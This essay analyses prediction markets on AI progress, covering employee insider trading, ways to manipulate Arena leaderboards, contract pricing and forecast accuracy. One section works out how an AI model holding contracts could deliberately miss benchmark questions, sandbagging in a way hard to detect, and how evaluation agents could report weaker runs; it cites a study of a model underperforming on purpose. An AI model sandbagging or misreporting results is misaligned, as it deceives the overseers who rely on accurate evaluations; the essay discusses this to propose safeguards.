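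An insider could have profited from the announcement without a contract on the Riemann hypothesis. Kalshi's price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, though other new results in mathematics may have contributed. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts at 5 cents before the announcement and sold them at 50 would have turned $500 into $5,000, if the order book had been deep enough. The price was still around 5% the week before the announcement, so there is no obvious sign that anyone traded heavily on the secret.

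When an AI model finds a proof, the proof is in its output before any employee reads it. An agent that could read that output and place orders could trade on it before the company's managers knew there was anything to keep secret. There is no known case of this.

In at least one confirmed case, an AI company's employee used its secrets to bet. OpenAI fired an employee after finding that they had used confidential company information on Polymarket and similar venues, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so they may have been on a product launch or something else. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that prediction markets had courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more accurate.

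Blockchain records also contain suspicious trades that nobody has tied to a named employee. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 brand-new wallets bet a total of $309,486, or about $24,000 each on average, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*. The same analysis flagged 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. As with the military bets, the timing could reflect a leak, a public clue or luck.

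A larger case involves bets on search trends rather than AI (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 prosecutors charged the Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Google-related contracts between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Prosecutors say he used an internal tool with a banner that read "Google Confidential". These are allegations, but the charges show that US prosecutors will pursue a Polymarket trader who lives in Switzerland.

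OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, and a spokesperson said this includes prediction markets. An employee who trades contracts on OpenAI's next release can still claim to have relied on public evidence. Banning employees from trading any contracts about the company would remove that defense. Either policy also has to cover trades by AI agents that employees run at home.

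### How to move a leaderboard

The public votes on Arena, so people who have bet on the ranking can vote too. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its Gemini 4 Argon by 1,539 points to 1,528, so Carbon would be expected to win about 51.6% of their head-to-head comparisons.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how many votes an attacker would need. If a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons against equally rated rivals, about 330 extra votes in its favour would raise its score by 11 points. But the attacker can't choose which models appear. If Arena drew two models at random from 100, the target would appear in one comparison out of 50, so the attacker would have to go through about 16,000 comparisons. A person would find that tedious, but software could do it easily unless Arena detected it.

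Arena hides models' names until after the vote, but a model's writing style can give it away. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation of Arena, roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. The researchers then worked with Arena's developers on defences, so the same attack should be harder now.

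Developers can influence the ranking without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. The advantage shrinks as the chosen version collects new votes, but a contract may settle before that happens.

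Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to please Arena's voters, which differed from the one it released. Arena changed its policies in response in April 2025. Arena also offers "style control", which adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers. Kalshi and Polymarket both settle on scores without that adjustment, so a model can still gain rank by writing longer or better-formatted answers that are no more correct.

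The release date gives a developer more influence than any of these methods. If a company has a model that would rank first, anyone who can move its launch from 30 December to 2 January can decide who wins the December contract. The effect depends on the venue. If Google released a model that overtook Carbon, traders holding Carbon on Kalshi would lose, while those holding Google on Polymarket would still win.

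The possible profit from betting is small for a large AI company but could be enough to motivate an employee or an outsider. Kalshi's terms set a position accountability level of $25,000 per model, above which the exchange can ask a trader to explain the position. For a trader holding 25,000 contracts, raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points adds $5,000 to the expected payout. But the total volume in Kalshi's October 2026 market was under $97,000, so buying that many contracts would have moved the price a lot. Manipulation is more worthwhile on Polymarket because its market is larger.

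### An AI model with money on its own result

A model that traded on its own benchmark score would profit most easily by deliberately scoring low. For example, a contract might pay out if a model scores at least 80% on a 500-question test. A model that answers 82% of such questions correctly on average has about an 89% chance of reaching that threshold. If it deliberately misses 16 of the roughly 410 questions it would otherwise get right, its chance falls to about 26%. If it holds 10,000 No contracts that pay $1 each, this raises their expected payout by about $6,300.

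The wrong answers would also be hard to notice. The score typically varies by about nine questions in either direction by chance, so a score 16 questions short on a single run could be mistaken for bad luck. An evaluator would have to repeat the test or compare the score with the model's results on similar questions.

There is no known case of an AI model betting on its own result and then changing it, but models have deliberately underperformed (sandbagged) in tests with other incentives. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability, then gave wrong answers on purpose. That model is long out of date, and protecting an ability is a different motive from making money, but the experiment shows that a model can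 deliberately underperform when it has an incentive to.

The betting version needs a connection between the trading agent and the tested model that ordinary trading agents lack. An agent that holds No contracts and the copy of the same model taking the test usually run on different computers with no shared memory. To help the agent, the copy would have to learn that it was being tested, the contract's terms and which side the agent had bought. It also couldn't help every agent built on the model if some held Yes and others held No.

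The risk is greater inside an AI company, where agents increasingly run experiments and evaluations. If an agent running a benchmark had a trading account, or worked for an employee with a position, profit would depend on the result the agent was supposed to measure. The agent could lower the score by choosing the weaker of two settings or reporting the less favourable run. If it held Yes contracts, it might instead cheat on the test to raise the score. A company can remove that incentive by barring every agent that trains, tests or releases a model from trading contracts about that model, and by hiding all betting positions from those agents. Independent evaluators can reduce the damage by publishing the number of runs and the settings in advance.

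### Why a distant price isn't a probability

Even without manipulation, the price of a contract that settles in several years can be far from the event's probability. At 4% interest, $1 in five years is worth 82 cents today, so a trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance and earns no interest on the contract shouldn't pay more than about 41 cents.

The same reasoning applies to someone buying No. A No contract with a 50% chance of paying is also worth 41 cents. Because a Yes and a No must together cost $1, No costs 41 cents when Yes costs 59 cents. Traders who all believe the chance is 50% therefore have no reason to correct a Yes price between 41 and 59 cents.

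If p is the chance of the event and d is today's value of $1 at settlement, the range runs from

pd to 1 − (1 − p)d.

The table shows it for a five-year contract at 4% interest, ignoring fees and the chance to sell early.

| True chance | Lowest price nobody would correct | Highest price nobody would correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 cents | 26 cents |
| 50% | 41 cents | 59 cents |
| 90% | 74 cents | 92 cents |

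A five-year contract on an unlikely AI milestone could therefore trade at 25 cents even if informed traders all put the chance at 10%. Buying No for 75 cents would usually make a profit, but putting the money in a savings account would earn more on average. For a contract that settles in a month, the range of prices at which savings would beat trading is only a third of a cent wide.

Interest on open positions narrows the range, and eliminates it if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere. Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in 2024, at a rate it can change. In 2025 Polymarket began paying 4% a year on positions in selected long-dated markets, mainly on elections, so a trader in a long-dated AI contract there has to check whether it qualifies. Kalshi doesn't mention interest in its terms for the top-model contract, but a month's interest on a 50-cent position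 would be less than a fifth of a cent anyway.

Another distortion arises if the event changes what money is worth to the people trading. Advanced AI might make most things cheap, or it might cause a disaster in which a winning bet is useless. If a dollar is worth m times as much to traders when the event happens as when it doesn't, the price is

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

With a 20% chance and m = 1/4, the price is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6 cents. The price can also be higher than the probability. People who expect AI to take their jobs might value a payout twice as much if the event happens, and with m = 2 the same 20% chance would trade at 33 cents.

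A reader can't calculate the chance of an event from the contract's price without knowing m. The AGI contract's 26% price for an announcement before 2028 would imply a 58% chance if m = 1/4 and a 15% chance if m = 2. However, the contract pays based on what OpenAI announces, whether or not the economy changes. Many traders may expect the announcement to change their lives little, in which case m is close to 1. For a monthly leaderboard contract, m should be very close to 1.

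The AGI prices oddly imply a 15% chance of an announcement in the remaining months of 2026, but only about 13% a year from 2027 to 2029 if OpenAI has made no announcement by then. A trader who expected AI to keep improving might expect the yearly chance to rise. The later prices could be low because buyers' cash is tied up for longer, or traders could be overpaying for the small chance of an announcement before 2027. Traders could also really believe that OpenAI will announce AGI either soon or not for years. The prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

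### How forecasts have compared with progress

The monthly leaderboard contracts are the easiest to score because they settle often and by a fixed rule, but forecasters can easily look accurate on them because the winner rarely changes. In 12 of the 14 months after August 2025, the company that had won Polymarket's previous contract won again. A forecaster who gave the previous winner an 86% chance every month would have had a Brier score of about 0.12, although nobody could have known that percentage in advance. To be useful, prices need to beat that score and, in particular, anticipate the two changes, when Anthropic replaced Google in February 2026 and Google returned in October.

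A price taken close to settlement would be an even easier test. On 24 November, when Google's models held the top three places, Google traded at 97.25% on Polymarket. Anyone who looked at the leaderboard could have made nearly the same forecast. A fairer comparison would use prices from the start of each month, before the next releases were public.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts on larger questions with what happened. The forecasts are mostly from surveys and panels, including one he joined, not from market prices.

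| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
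| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem like those with a Millennium Prize | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers asked in December 2024) | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

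Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read leaders' six-month predictions as 6 to 18 months would have done well. Leaders have a commercial reason to exaggerate, but they also see results before anyone else.

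The misses are less independent than the number of rows suggests, because one mistake could have caused most of them. Progress had sped up after 2024, and forecasters who expected it to return to the older trend would have been wrong on most of these questions. Todd made that mistake in early 2025. He also overlooked that, on the curve he had in mind, raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%.

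Not every AI forecast should be corrected upwards. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasts of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad were also too low. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of fast progress, gave it more than 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result was more than twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, but one event can't prove either forecast wrong.

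### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Most of the recorded forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis come from small markets that don't use real money. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* showed a 75% chance of no proof. In April, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. In June, a Manifold question on whether an AI program would settle the hypothesis before 2035 stood at 41.9%, according to CoinRithm.

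Metaculus's projected date was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't update their answers, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though still not one close to 2026.

An AI forecaster made the same mistake with more confidence. When asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later reviewed its answer and concluded that its biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about such a narrow window unless they have heard something. A trading agent can make this error whenever an exchange lists an oddly specific contract or a large order arrives with no news to explain it.

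Claude's error is striking because AI forecasters had become very good at ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the day before the announcement, that they equalled or beat the best humans on standard forecasting tests. Those systems were mostly specialised products, and general models such as Claude were about six months behind. Standard questions often have a long history of similar events, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had been open for over 150 years and the decisive evidence was inside one company. Better reasoning about public evidence can't fully replace that information.

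Mowshowitz thought the earlier 5% price for P versus NP had been too low, but he called the jump above 50% after the announcement an overreaction. On 25 November traders also gave a 16% chance to a verified answer before the end of the year, which he considered too high. The prices for later deadlines seemed too low by comparison, so even contracts on the same problem were not reliably priced relative to each other.

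### Clear results that settle late

A short-term contract on a leaderboard rank pays within about a day, based on a number anyone can check, but ranking first with Arena's voters doesn't show that a model is the best for programming or science. A long-term contract on a mathematical proof is about a far more important achievement, though traders can disagree for years about whether the proof counts.

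A contract on the Riemann result could settle on any of several dates. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean verified it within days. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), computer verification alone doesn't meet the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it, which could take a long time because the AI's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages.

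Manifold's February question requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. Traders also bet on whether a human, an AI model or a collaboration found the proof. Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the work, so collaboration seems the natural answer, but someone who had bet on "AI model" could argue otherwise. A trader who correctly predicts that the hypothesis will be settled can still lose by being wrong about the date or who gets credit.

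Slow settlement also lowers a contract's price after everyone knows the answer. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 after two years of review is worth about 92 cents now, which a reader could mistake for an 8% chance that the proof is wrong. An exchange can avoid much of this problem by listing separate contracts on a Lean-verified proof, journal publication and the Clay prize. The difference between their prices would then show how long traders expected acceptance to take, though each contract would have fewer traders.

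### Testing the effect of AI traders

AI traders seem to have improved quickly during 2026. All six agents in Prediction Arena lost money on Kalshi between January and March. By July, a forecasting company's founder had told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder reported beating both Kalshi and Polymarket by about 25%. Alexander believed both founders. Their accounts don't show the average return, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, but they suggest that skilled AI traders existed by mid-2026.

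A researcher could therefore compare prices from 2025 with prices from July 2026 onwards and leave out the months between. The comparison should use the same kind of contract at the same length of time before settlement, such as top-model contracts two weeks before the deadline. The researcher could measure the Brier score, the spread, and how quickly prices move after a public release.

A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of better traders and harder questions, because the pace of AI progress also changed. Contracts that few AI agents trade can serve as a control group. If the Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.12 on contracts with many agents and from 0.16 to 0.15 on the others, the estimated effect of the agents is an improvement of 0.02. To check whether the questions had become harder, the researcher could also run one unchanged forecasting model on every question,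 using only information available at the time.

Small samples are a more stubborn problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the number of independent contracts needed in each period is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / D²,

where s is the standard deviation of the score from one contract to the next and D is the improvement. With s = 0.2 and D = 0.03, n is about 700. One leaderboard contract a month would take 58 years to provide that many. Researchers would have to pool many kinds of AI-progress contract, and contracts that depend on the same release wouldn't count as independent.

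Average accuracy could also hide a new risk, which is that agents with similar errors might improve most prices slightly but make the rare large misses worse. A market full of forecasters like Claude would have made the miss on the Riemann hypothesis worse. The test should therefore report the accuracy of prices before surprises separately from their accuracy when nothing changed. It should also compare each price with an AI forecast made without seeing that price. If the two are equally accurate, the market adds little that a reader couldn't get from the AI. If the price is more accurate, part of its advantage may come from insiders.

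An exchange could run a much stronger test by randomizing when AI agents may trade its new AI-progress contracts. It could require customers to label AI agents' orders, admit the agents immediately to a random half of the contracts, and keep them out of the other half for two weeks. On the last day of the delay, it could compare prices in the two groups. Random assignment would make the groups comparable regardless of how AI progressed during the delay.
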